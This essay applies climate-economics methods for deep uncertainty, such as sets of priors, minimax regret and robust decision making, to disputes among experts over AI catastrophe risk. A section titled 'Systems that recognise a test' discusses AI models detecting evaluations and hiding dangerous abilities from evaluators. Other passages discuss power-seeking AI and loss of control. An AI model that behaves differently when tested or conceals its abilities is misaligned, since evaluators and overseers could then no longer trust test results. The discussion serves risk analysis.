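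However, a trial tests only one of the steps that lead to harm. If AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory, the forecasters' estimate of outbreak risk would only about double, because a terrorist would still have to want an epidemic, obtain materials and avoid detection. The sceptics' doubts about loss of control concern several steps, so a laboratory result about one step would not address their doubts about the others.

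Trials cannot answer some of the questions. Nobody can run a randomized trial of a global licensing rule, because there is only one world to test it on. An experiment on present systems cannot show how a much more capable one would behave unless the camps already agree that behaviour carries over, and Yampolskiy argues that a single failure at that stage would be final. China's reaction to an American pause would be one event with many causes.

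Waiting would not narrow the set much either. Suppose one camp puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years at 1 per cent and another puts it at 0.01 per cent. Five safe years would lower the odds that the first camp is right by only about 1 per cent, because both camps thought a safe outcome very likely. A catastrophe would decisively favour the first camp.

### Evidence that stays inside companies

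Climate scientists work mostly with public data, such as temperature records and the CMIP simulations, but much of the best evidence about AI belongs to the companies that build it. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data that Anthropic had provided. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

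That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who fears a race. But because of the redactions, an official has to update on METR's conclusion without seeing the data behind it, so her likelihoods depend on how much she trusts METR. Sceptics and concerned experts may trust it to different degrees, so the same publication may move them by different amounts. Automated research is also the subject on which the *AI 2027* writers and their critics most need shared evidence.

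Selective publication also weakens the evidence, even if every published result is true. Suppose a safe system has a 90 per cent chance of a reassuring test result and a dangerous one has a 50 per cent chance. A single reassuring test multiplies the odds on safety by 1.8. If a company runs three independent tests and publishes only one reassuring result, it will have one to publish 99.9 per cent of the time for a safe system and 87.5 per cent of the time for a dangerous one, so the published result multiplies the odds by only 1.14. An outsider who doesn't know how many tests the company ran can't tell which figure to use. Companies could fix this by announcing their tests in advance, as medical researchers register trials, without publishing any detail that would help a rival.

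### Systems that recognise a test

A test may also give the wrong result if the system recognises it and behaves differently. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models can often recognise evaluations. They showed models records of AI systems at work, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the evaluation 83 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for people. A system would need to recognise a test in order to hide something during it, but recognising a test does not mean cheating on it.

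Suppose a safe system passes a test 95 per cent of the time, and a dangerous one passes 20 per cent of the time when it does not detect the test. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is safe by almost five. If a dangerous system detects the test 80 per cent of the time, and then passes as often as a safe one, its overall pass rate rises to 80 per cent and a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A failure remains informative, because a dangerous system would still fail four times as often as a safe one.

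The camps are likely to disagree about these numbers because they disagree about whether AI systems have goals worth hiding. Someone who regards AI as a tool will take a clean result as good evidence that the product is safe, while someone who expects AI to scheme will give it almost no weight, since a scheming system might behave well just to pass the test. Climate scientists have to correct for badly placed thermometers and changes in how ships measured sea temperature, but not for the climate changing because it is being measured.

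This weakens the best crux the 22 forecasters found. Blake and Yael were expected to move closer mainly because METR or a similar group would probably look for dangerous abilities and not find them. If Yael came to suspect that AI systems were hiding those abilities from evaluators, years of clean results would give her little reason to lower her forecast.

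## Where the probabilities come from

People can only use evidence to revise probabilities they already hold. In climate economics, these probabilities are well regarded because most come from scientific models. Heal and Millner call them "conditionally objective", meaning they follow from a model if the model is correct. Other scientists can therefore check them, but the weight a planner gives a distribution does not come from a calculation anyone could repeat.

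That is why Heal and Millner want planners to keep the two kinds of number separate. They quote Itzhak Gilboa and two colleagues, who object that standard theory requires a single number for every question and doesn't allow an answer such as "I'm not so sure".

An AI camp's probability is usually people's opinion rather than the output of a model. How much this matters for applying climate ensemble methods to AI risk depends on how much of a climate distribution is also opinion.

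### How a sensitivity distribution is made

In a simple climate model, researchers can choose the sensitivity. They run the model with many values, compare each simulated temperature record with the real one, and give more probability to the values that fit better. *An observation-based scaling model for climate sensitivity estimates and global projections* lists five studies of this kind, with ranges as different as 0.9 to 3.2 °C and 2.1 to 7.1 °C.

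To get a distribution from fit, the researcher must also assign each value a probability before she looks at the evidence. Bayes's rule then combines the two. So the prior she gives the economist depends on an earlier prior of her own.

Even a flat starting distribution requires choosing which quantity it is flat over. Sensitivity, S, equals −F/λ, where F is the extra energy and λ is the net feedback. If F is fixed and every value of λ is equally likely, the probability density of S is proportional to 1/S². A sensitivity between 3 and 4 °C is then 3.5 times as likely as one between 6 and 7 °C before any evidence is considered. If the distribution is flat over S instead, the two ranges are equally likely.

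Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) tried both approaches in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, which helped narrow the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity.

| Starting distribution and evidence | 66% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Flat over feedbacks, all evidence (main result) | 2.6–3.9 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| Flat over sensitivity, all evidence | 2.8–4.5 °C | 2.4–5.7 °C |
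| Flat over sensitivity, no evidence on individual processes | 2.8–5.2 °C | 2.3–6.9 °C |

The first two rows use the same evidence. Changing the starting distribution barely affects the bottom of the range, but it raises the top by a full degree. Sherwood and colleagues prefer the first version because a distribution that is flat over sensitivity assumes that the separate feedbacks tend to cancel out. Anyone who started from it would have to revise her view of clouds after learning something about ice. That is a good reason to prefer the first version, but accepting it is a matter of judgment rather than measurement.

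The top of the range also mattered most to the economics. Millner and colleagues admit in a footnote that observations constrain these upper tails poorly, and that the tails "depend heavily on scientists' subjective choice of prior". They count this in favour of their approach, since it is one more reason to doubt that any single distribution is right. It also weakens the distinction that Heal and Millner draw. A sensitivity distribution is conditionally objective only if "the model" includes the scientist's prior, and the supposedly objective part of the analysis then contains some of the scientist's opinion.

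Researchers must also use judgement to choose which published measurements to believe and which model to interpret them with. Marvel and Webb (2024) make this point in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, which looks back at the 2020 assessment they helped to write. That assessment drew on the literature to estimate that the Earth was about 5 °C cooler at the depth of the last ice age, with a 95 per cent range of 3 to 7 °C. A study from the same year estimated 6.1 °C, give or take less than half a degree, and had a lower estimate of the forcing that caused the cooling. Marvel and Webb put each set of figures into the same simple model with the same flat prior. The first set gave a sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.7 °C and the second 2.6 to 4.7 °C. They also judge that the second study may be biased towards cold and its uncertainty range too narrow.

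Feedbacks may have had a different strength in an icy world than they will have in a warm one. The simplest model assumes the strength is the same. A slightly richer one adds a term for the difference, and the researcher needs a starting distribution for that term too.

These choices don't make the distributions arbitrary, because they are written down and another scientist can change one and see how the result changes. For example, *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* replaces the estimate of one cloud feedback, keeps every other input the same and recalculates the distribution. Marvel and Webb want future assessments to go further by openly collecting starting distributions from many experts, so that readers can see whose judgement was used.

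### Asking climate scientists directly

Some climate probabilities are expert judgments with no calculation behind them. In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published long interviews with 16 climate scientists, each of whom gave a personal probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. One expected almost no warming, far less than the others. Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed 14 leading scientists for a similar study in 2010. Ten of them put the chance that sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C at more than 17 per cent. Even for a moderate rise in greenhouse gases, their median forecasts of warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C, and the middle halves of some experts' distributions did not overlap.

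Probabilities for tipping points depend even more on this kind of judgement. For *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues collected estimates from 43 scientists for five large changes, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. The scientists could give ranges instead of exact probabilities, which let them express their uncertainty. From these answers, the researchers calculated cautious lower limits on the chance of triggering at least one of the five changes. The limit was 16 per cent for warming of 2 to 4 °C above the 2000 level and 56 per cent for warming of more than 4 °C.

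These numbers resemble forecasts of an AI catastrophe in that they are opinions about unprecedented events, and the experts disagree. Climate experts can point to much more evidence when challenged, though this is a difference of degree. Opinions varied on the West Antarctic ice sheet, for example. *The odds of tipping*, a press release from PIK, the German institute behind the study, suggests that some of the higher estimates reflected recent observations. Glaciers on the Antarctic peninsula had sped up after the ice shelves in front of them broke apart, and a sceptical colleague could measure the same glaciers.

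### Asking about an AI catastrophe

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known survey on AI risk in 2023, with answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen *because humans could not control AI*. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted herself, but an official would get a number twice as high by asking the narrower one.

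The same survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines would be able to do every occupation. The median dates were 2047 and 2116, although an occupation is roughly a set of tasks. The answer scale can matter even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed members of the public the odds of some familiar rare events before asking about extinction, their typical estimate was thousands of times lower than that of people who simply gave a percentage.

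It is also hard to know whose views these figures represent. About 15 per cent of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part, and those who find the subject important or ridiculous may have been more likely to respond. Tournament organisers choose people for their forecasting record or expertise, while the adversarial collaboration that produced the 20 and 0.12 per cent figures selected participants because they disagreed. A personal estimate given in an interview, like Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, is one person's view, usually given without showing how they reached it.

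Probabilities can also differ because studies define catastrophe or summarise answers differently. For 2030, the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave 21.5 per cent for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 0.3 per cent for a global catastrophe from AI. The Delphi study counted losses of $100 billion as catastrophic. It also reported averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, whereas the Institute reported typical answers. An official who took the two figures for rival worldviews and put both in one set of priors would be treating a difference between study methods as ambiguity about AI.

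### Building the number from steps

A forecaster can show more of her reasoning by splitting the catastrophe into stages. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a report on power-seeking AI. He gave a probability to each of six claims about the period up to 2070, assuming the earlier claims were true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that plans strategically and has advanced skills | 65% |
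| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still tempting to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, the six come to about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

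All six inputs are judgements. Multiplying them to get 5 per cent is as objective as any calculation in climate science, but the model cannot be tested against past catastrophes to see whether these are the right six. Other researchers who reviewed the report supplied their own numbers, which differed widely, and a few were reluctant to use the breakdown at all. A long chain can also leave out other routes to the same outcome, which makes the product too low.

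A later modelling project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive program and gave each of his probabilities a spread instead of a single value. As the modellers widened the spreads, the median chance of catastrophe fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, so greater uncertainty seemed to make catastrophe less likely. The same effect appears in a simpler case. If catastrophe requires two steps, and the right probability for each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 per cent, the product is equally likely to be 1, 9, 9 or 81 per cent. Its median is 9 per cent, but its mean is 25 per cent, the same as if each step were simply given a probability of 50 per cent. If survival instead requires two things to go right, with the same spreads, the median chance of survival is 9 per cent. Uncertainty then raises the median chance of catastrophe from 75 to 91 per cent, while the mean stays at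 75 per cent. The mean is the relevant figure for an official who maximises expected utility, and it hardly changed in the project's calculations.

The same program let users weigh Carlsmith's argument against broader considerations, such as how often earlier predictions of doom have failed. This is sensible, but the weights are also a matter of judgment.

Two approaches from 2025 use more data, or are at least more systematic. SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of cyberattacks that use AI. Each model breaks an attack into steps and starts from an AI system's measured score on tests of hacking skill. Experts, and language models standing in for experts, then used judgment to estimate what a given score would mean for the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage.

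Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, borrow from insurance. American insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, down to the street corner and the wind. Carpenter and colleagues propose the same for AI: one team writes detailed stories of catastrophe, a separate team of underwriters puts a probability and a cost on each, and the two repeat the process. In the simplest version, total losses up to time t are

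X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the cost of one. For the bomb in Atlanta, an insurer can look up the buildings and workers it covers, so much of Z comes from records and only the chance of an attack is a guess. For most AI disasters both are guesses. Carpenter and colleagues think the deeper problem is that nobody can list the disasters in the first place, whereas climate scientists have quantities such as temperature and sea level to attach probabilities to. Their process would lengthen the list. A vivid story may also make an event seem likelier than it is, which is one reason to keep the storytellers away from the underwriters.

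| | Climate sensitivity | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Measured, sometimes indirectly (ice-age temperatures) | Measured for current systems (test scores, laboratory trials) |
| Link from data to outcome | Physical equations with some judged corrections | Judged at nearly every step |
| Starting probabilities | Judged | Judged |
| Past cases to check against | Past climates | None |

### The case for a single number

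A strict Bayesian could now object to the whole transfer. Suppose an official gives equal weight to the groups that forecast 20 and 0.12 per cent. On the Bayesian's view she has already stated a probability:

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 10.06 per cent

The forecasts and her weights are both degrees of belief. If both are opinion, she has no reason to average one in the ordinary way and apply a concave function to the other.

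The line between the layers is uncomfortably easy to move. Suppose a catastrophe has a utility of 0 and any other outcome 100, and the official uses φ(U) = −1/U³. If she keeps the two forecasts apart, her outlook is worth as much as a guaranteed utility of 87.8. Now suppose that a single adviser listens to both groups, finds them equally credible and reports 10.06 per cent. The official then has only one prior, so φ makes no difference and the same outlook is worth 89.9. The value has changed because the adviser did the averaging instead of the official, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

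Climate economists face a version of this problem, since Sherwood and colleagues could have blended their two starting distributions into one curve or published both. But a climate economist can defend where she draws the line by saying that a calculation settles what is on one side of it, while with AI camps the line depends on how somebody sorted people into groups.

Defenders of the smooth model can answer that it doesn't require an objective first layer. Klibanoff and colleagues' own example was a manager with several experts, whose forecasts were presumably opinions. The model requires some probabilities to be better founded than others, and opinions do differ in this way. A forecast of how many novices will succeed in a laboratory can draw on a trial with 153 of them, but a forecast of whether a superintelligence would let people correct it has no similar evidence to draw on. An official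 can reasonably trust the first forecast more than the second, even if both are 10 per cent.

The Bayesian can accept this and still use a single probability, because her confidence in it shows in how far new evidence would move it. Suppose one person has seen 1,000 comparable cases, of which 250 went badly, and another has seen four, of which one went badly. Both put the probability of a bad outcome at 25 per cent. After one more bad case, the first person's estimate rises to 25.1 per cent and the second's to 40 per cent. This difference matters a great deal when they are deciding whether to wait and gather evidence, but in the Bayesian's view it should not affect a choice they have to make today.

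I don't think anyone has a knock-down answer to that, and Heal and Millner do not pretend to.

They call the single-number view defensible and say that consistency requires its hard guesses. They find it hard to accept only where policy advice is supposed to be scientific, and they would reserve the alternatives for problems with many plausible models, little chance of validating them and enormous stakes. AI risk fits that description at least as well as climate change does, but it lacks the gap in quality between the two layers, on which much of their argument depended. An official can still be averse to ambiguity about AI, but she would be choosing how to treat disagreement among people, and that choice would not have the authority of physics.

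### Reporting ignorance separately

If a single number hides how much an expert knows, she could report more than one. Lohn (2026) proposes this in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If you judge only by the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

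For AI, an expert would divide 100 per cent among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N)

Lohn's main example is a pair of experts who both say 25 per cent. One has the triplet (0.25, 0.75, 0) and the other (0.001, 0.003, 0.996).

| | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's rule | Probability if ignorance is split evenly |
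|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| (0.25, 0.75, 0) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% | 49.9% |

The first expert thinks she understands the problem and that a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. The second has almost no evidence either way. A policymaker would want to know which expert she was talking to, but she couldn't tell from the answer "25 per cent".

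However, the two triplets imply the same probability in the last column only because Lohn's rule leaves out ignorance and takes the ratio of the small amounts of evidence that remain. Someone who divided the ignorance equally between catastrophe and safety would get nearly 50 per cent for the second expert. The triplet does not specify how to turn ignorance into a probability, which is much of what the camps are arguing about.

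Lohn also applies the idea to the sceptics and concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration, whose initial forecasts were about 0.1 and 25 per cent respectively. With enough ignorance on the concerned side, both groups could have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05 per cent, and differ only over the evidence against it. This is only an arithmetical possibility, because nobody asked the participants about the evidence for and against separately, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to different beliefs. Asking how strong they thought the evidence was on each side would have shown whether their beliefs differed. Adding those two questions to the next survey would take little effort and be worthwhile.

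Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, because each has some evidence for it and neither has any against. If they assign the rest to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2 per cent and another gives 3. These rules assume independent evidence, but AI experts have mostly read the same arguments. When evidence overlaps, Lohn suggests a kind of averaging that gives a result between the two experts' figures. He concedes that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability.

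The triplets also don't determine which policy to choose. Lohn warns that it is not always legitimate to treat belief and plausibility as the limits of a set of priors. If the official did so and followed the maxmin rule, she would plan for a 99.7 per cent chance of catastrophe, based on the assessment of the expert who knew least. Lohn expects large plausibility figures to motivate stronger action, but it may be just as plausible, in his sense, that the stronger action would itself end badly.

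### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting old craters and calculating orbits, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no past cases or agreed theory to work from. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, these forecasters are therefore expressing feelings as numbers. They add that a government that restricts what people do owes them reasons they can examine, rather than a stranger's hunch.

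A good forecasting record does not help much, because the usual scores barely penalise mistakes about rare events. Under the common squared-error score, someone who says 1 per cent when the true chance is 0.1 per cent is penalised for the error, on average, exactly as much as someone who says 50.9 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent, even though the first forecaster has exaggerated the danger tenfold. Detecting that exaggeration would take a very large number of questions, and extinction can happen only once.

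This argument seems partly right, but it may rule out too much. The estimates that Kriegler and colleagues collected are also judgements about events without close precedent, and it would be odd to tell governments to ignore them. Sets of priors are also meant for cases where probabilities are unreliable. An official who refuses to use a probability still acts as if she had one. Suppose a restriction would halve the risk of a catastrophe but lower utility by 5 points, on a scale where the catastrophe would lower it by 100. The restriction is worth having if the risk without it is above 10 per cent, so an official who rejects it is acting as if the risk is lower than that.

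The example also shows what worries Narayanan and Kapoor. The forecasts of 20 and 0.12 per cent are on opposite sides of that line, and their average, 10.06, is just above it. If she gave the sceptics 51 per cent of the weight instead of 50, the average would be 9.86 and the restriction would fail, yet nobody can justify a weight that precisely.

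## Decision methods that ask for less

An official who cannot justify a weight of 51 per cent over one of 50 might prefer a rule that needs no weights. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, and a related group allows for the possibility that every camp is wrong.

### Waiting for every camp to agree

The least demanding rule ranks one policy above another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set:

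a beats b if EUₘ(a) > EUₘ(b) for every m

In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, Bewley (2002) derives this *unanimity rule* by dropping Savage's axiom that a person can compare any two options. An official who used the rule would not need second-order weights or φ. She would only have to ask each camp which of two policies it preferred, not by how much.

But this rule will often give her no answer. In the three-camp example, only the loss-of-control camp favours the restriction, so neither policy ranks above the other. Climate economists would have the same problem if they included van der Ploeg's model for sceptics. Abatement has a cost but no benefit in that model, so they could never rank a cut in emissions above doing nothing. Heal and Millner complain that the rule gives no ranking even if 999 out of 1,000 distributions favour the same policy.

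Bewley adds an assumption of *inertia*: people keep to their existing plans unless a new option is better under every prior. He accepts that rationality does not require this, but it prevents a series of changes that leaves every camp worse off. Suppose a government repeals the restriction, and the next government brings it back in a clumsier form that is worth one point less to every camp than the original. Neither step violates the unanimity rule, because the camps disagree about both. Yet all three camps think the country is worse off than when it began. With inertia, neither government would have made a change.

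For AI, inertia would usually mean no new restriction, since few governments already plan one. But companies keep training more capable models while the law stays the same. Someone who took the current technology, rather than the current law, as the starting point could use the same rule to defend a pause.

### Minimising regret

*Minimax regret* always gives an answer, apart from ties. A policy's regret under a prior is the amount by which it falls short of the best available policy under that prior:

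Rₘ(a) = max_d EUₘ(d) − EUₘ(a)

Here d runs over all available policies. The decision-maker finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Heal and Millner note that Savage recommended the rule for situations with little information.

If the official does not restrict AI, her largest regret is 25, because the loss-of-control camp thinks she could have had 85 instead of 60. If she does restrict it, her largest regret is 15, because the power-and-rivalry camp thinks she could have had 70 instead of 55. To minimize her largest regret, she therefore restricts AI. The maxmin rule favors not restricting, because it compares only the lowest figures, which are 60 without restriction and 55 with it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in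 special cases.

Regret depends on how much difference each camp thinks a policy would make, not on how pessimistic the camp is overall. If the loss-of-control camp lowered both of its figures by 10, every regret would stay the same, but the maxmin rule would switch to the restriction. This is useful when camps agree on little except the size of a policy's effect. However, the official still has to measure those effects on one scale, and a small camp that claims enormous stakes can determine the choice because regret isn't weighted by credibility.

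The choice can also depend on policies that nobody will adopt. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme to build powerful AI before any rival does, worth 40 to the loss-of-control camp, 80 to the normal-technology camp and 85 to the power-and-rivalry camp. Its largest regret is 45, too high for it to be chosen. But it raises the value of the power-and-rivalry camp's best option from 70 to 85, which raises the restriction's largest regret to 30. The largest regret without a restriction is still 25, so the official now leaves AI unrestricted. A lobbyist who understood the rule could change the decision by adding an option like this to the list.

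Climate economists already use minimax regret. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes the maxmin rule as often too conservative, and cites a 2012 study by Iverson that applied minimax regret to DICE with rival values for climate sensitivity, damages and the weight on environmental goals. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over uncertain parameters but keeps rival model structures separate, because experts have no strong consensus about which is right. It then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the structures, and finds that this approach leads to faster emissions cuts.

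An official could copy this design by averaging the forecasts within each AI camp and comparing regrets between camps. She would still need a list of outcomes that the camps share and a forecast from each camp for every policy.

### Adding a third option

So far the official has had only two policies to choose from, and each looks terrible to one camp. Looking for a third policy might help her more than looking for another decision rule.

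One candidate is *incident readiness*, or preparing to respond when an AI system causes serious harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that current safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and neglect what happens afterwards. He proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. A company might also post a bond, which it would forfeit if it failed to act when its trigger was met. Organisations can file these plans without agreeing on how likely the scenarios are.

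Suppose incident readiness without the restriction is worth 68, 94 and 73 to the three camps. As before, the rows for the curved functions show the guaranteed utility that would earn each score.

| Invented figures | No restriction | Restriction | Incident readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control camp | 60 | 85 | 68 |
| Normal-technology camp | 95 | 90 | 94 |
| Power-and-rivalry camp | 70 | 55 | 73 |
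| Plain average | 75 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| φ(U) = −1/U | 72.3 | 73.1 | 76.8 |
| φ(U) = −1/U³ | 70.1 | 69.3 | 75.6 |
| Maxmin | 60 | 55 | 68 |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 25 | 18 | 17 |

The average, both smooth rules, maxmin and minimax regret now all choose incident readiness. The unanimity rule still doesn't rank any of the options, because the normal-technology camp slightly prefers doing nothing and the loss-of-control camp much prefers the restriction.

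The figures were chosen to produce this agreement, but they are not absurd. Rehearsed plans would help with early failures but not with a system that nobody can switch off, so the loss-of-control camp gains only 8 points. Mengesha himself says that prevention still dominates expected-value calculations about existential risk. But if the loss-of-control camp valued readiness at just 66 instead of 68, its regret would be 19, and minimax regret would again select the restriction.

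If that camp thought readiness would make companies more reckless, it might put the figure at 58. None of the five rules would then select readiness, and each would produce the same answer as before. If the normal-technology camp raised its figure for readiness to 96, all three camps would prefer readiness to doing nothing, and even the unanimity rule would at least let the official eliminate doing nothing.

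### Testing policies against many futures

*Robust decision making*, which researchers at the American institute RAND developed, gives policy analysts a systematic way to look for such options. An analyst builds a computer model of the problem and runs each candidate policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, rather than starting with a forecast. She marks the futures in which the policy falls below an acceptable standard, looks for what those failures have in common, changes the policy and tries again.

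*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on LessWrong, explains the idea with the board game Othello. One unexpected move would make a plan based on predicting the opponent's whole game useless, so a player could instead test simple strategies on billions of simulated games. She might find that turning over as many pieces as possible works very badly, while keeping many moves open works fairly well until the endgame. She would then start by keeping moves open and prepare a different strategy for the endgame. Planners use *signpost* to mean an observable event, such as the start of the endgame, when they switch to a plan they have already prepared.

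Suppose an analyst runs the AI restriction through 1,000 futures and it fails in 200. In 200 of the 1,000, rivals keep racing and steal American models, and the restriction fails in 160 of those. That combination therefore accounts for four-fifths of all the failures, and the restriction fails in four-fifths of the futures that contain it. The analyst would add better protection against theft and test the new version. She could not conclude that the restriction has a 20 per cent chance of failing, because she chose which futures to run. If she had included more futures with racing rivals, it would have failed more often.

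Someone also has to choose the value below which a policy fails. If every camp must value a policy at 65 or more, only incident readiness passes. If the minimum is 70, each of the three policies fails with exactly one camp.

For AI, the main obstacle is the model itself. Climate analysts can run a model like DICE thousands of times with different combinations of input values, but the AI camps disagree about which relations such a model should contain. An analyst could write one model for each camp and test policies on all of them. The LessWrong proposal recommends this kind of computer modelling for AI governance, though its author knew of nobody doing it.

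Less formal versions exist. *AI Preparedness*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), began with more than 40 policies for Europe and five possible futures. Depending on the future, AI progress levels off, AI automates its own research, a few companies dominate, the United States and China race, or governments cooperate after an alarming incident. Evaluators judged how well each policy would work in each future and how urgent and politically feasible it was. CFG kept 20, including hiring AI experts into government, defending hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks, and funding safety research.

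This does apply robustness to AI policy, but it relies on the evaluators' judgement where robust decision making would use simulations. CFG also wanted policies that would strengthen Europe's position, which is a different goal from reducing the risk of catastrophe. Its list includes more computing capacity and a joint European laboratory to train advanced models, and some in the loss-of-control camp would probably expect both to increase the danger. CFG acknowledges that present policies will affect which futures are possible. A measure could therefore do well in all five futures and still make the worst of them more likely.

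RAND uses role-playing exercises. Rich Girven reports that his team ran 52 two-hour sessions in a year, using nine crisis scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten such exercises, in which 119 participants had to deal with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus while states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. These exercises can expose a missing plan or an agency without the authority to act, but they can't show whether a plan would work, because the people running the game decide how the virus or the AI responds.

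Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a strategy in this spirit. They want the United States to aim to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its long-term options open, rather than to win or slow the AI race. A member of the loss-of-control camp could reply that some courses have to be prevented because nobody would survive them.

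### When every model could be wrong

All these methods can still fail if the truth is outside the set. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish ambiguity from misspecification, where a model's own probabilities are wrong in some unknown way. Hansen has also worked with Massimo Marinacci and other decision theorists on rules for misspecified models.

The basic idea is to let an imaginary opponent alter a model's probabilities in order to hurt the decision-maker, but to charge the opponent for every alteration. For camp m, the value of a policy becomes

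Vₘ(a) = min over q of { E_q[u(a)] + κ D(q, πₘ) }

Here πₘ is the camp's own distribution, q is an altered one, and D is relative entropy, which measures how far q is from πₘ. κ (kappa) sets the opponent's penalty for moving q away from πₘ. If κ is very large, the opponent changes almost nothing and the decision-maker trusts the camp. If κ is small, she plans for something close to the worst outcome the camp considers possible.

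Suppose a catastrophe has a utility of 0 and anything else has a utility of 100. The opponent's best move is to multiply the odds of catastrophe by e^(100/κ). With κ = 100, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, so the concerned forecasters' 20 per cent becomes 40 per cent and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent becomes 0.33 per cent. The official can compare the camps using these cautious values, for example with the maxmin rule, without assigning probabilities to the many ways each camp might be mistaken.

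The official does have to choose a value for κ. Economists can do this by asking whether past data would distinguish an altered model from the original, and allowing only alterations that would be hard to detect. There is no record of AI catastrophes to use in this way, and the choice has large effects. The sceptics' own forecast does not justify the earlier restriction, which halves the risk but lowers utility by 5. Reducing κ to about 14 would justify it, but the official would then be treating their 0.12 per cent risk as if it were 60 per cent.

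More seriously, the opponent can only multiply probabilities that the camp has supplied. If a camp assigns zero probability to an AI escaping human control, the altered probability is still zero, however small κ is. The method therefore protects an official if a camp has misjudged a danger, but not if the camp has left it out. She could partly avoid this by asking only about coarse outcomes, such as catastrophe from any cause, provided nobody answers zero.

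### Agreement for different reasons

Governments may find it easiest to skip the rules and adopt whatever the camps already agree on. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin thought such agreement could be worthless. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect foreign goods and ideas to sweep away a way of life they consider backward. The others treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*, because people agree on what to do for conflicting reasons, and he denies that it gives an outside funder any reason to build the bridge.

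The same thing could happen with a law that makes AI companies disclose their safety tests. Suppose one camp wants strict regulation and thinks the law has an 80 per cent chance of leading to it. Another camp wants to avoid strict regulation and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the law will reassure voters and prevent it. Without the law, both put the chance of strict regulation at 50 per cent. Both camps will therefore support the law because each expects it to help, although only one can get what it wants. An official who gave their forecasts equal weight would put the chance of strict regulation at 50 per cent, the same as without the law.

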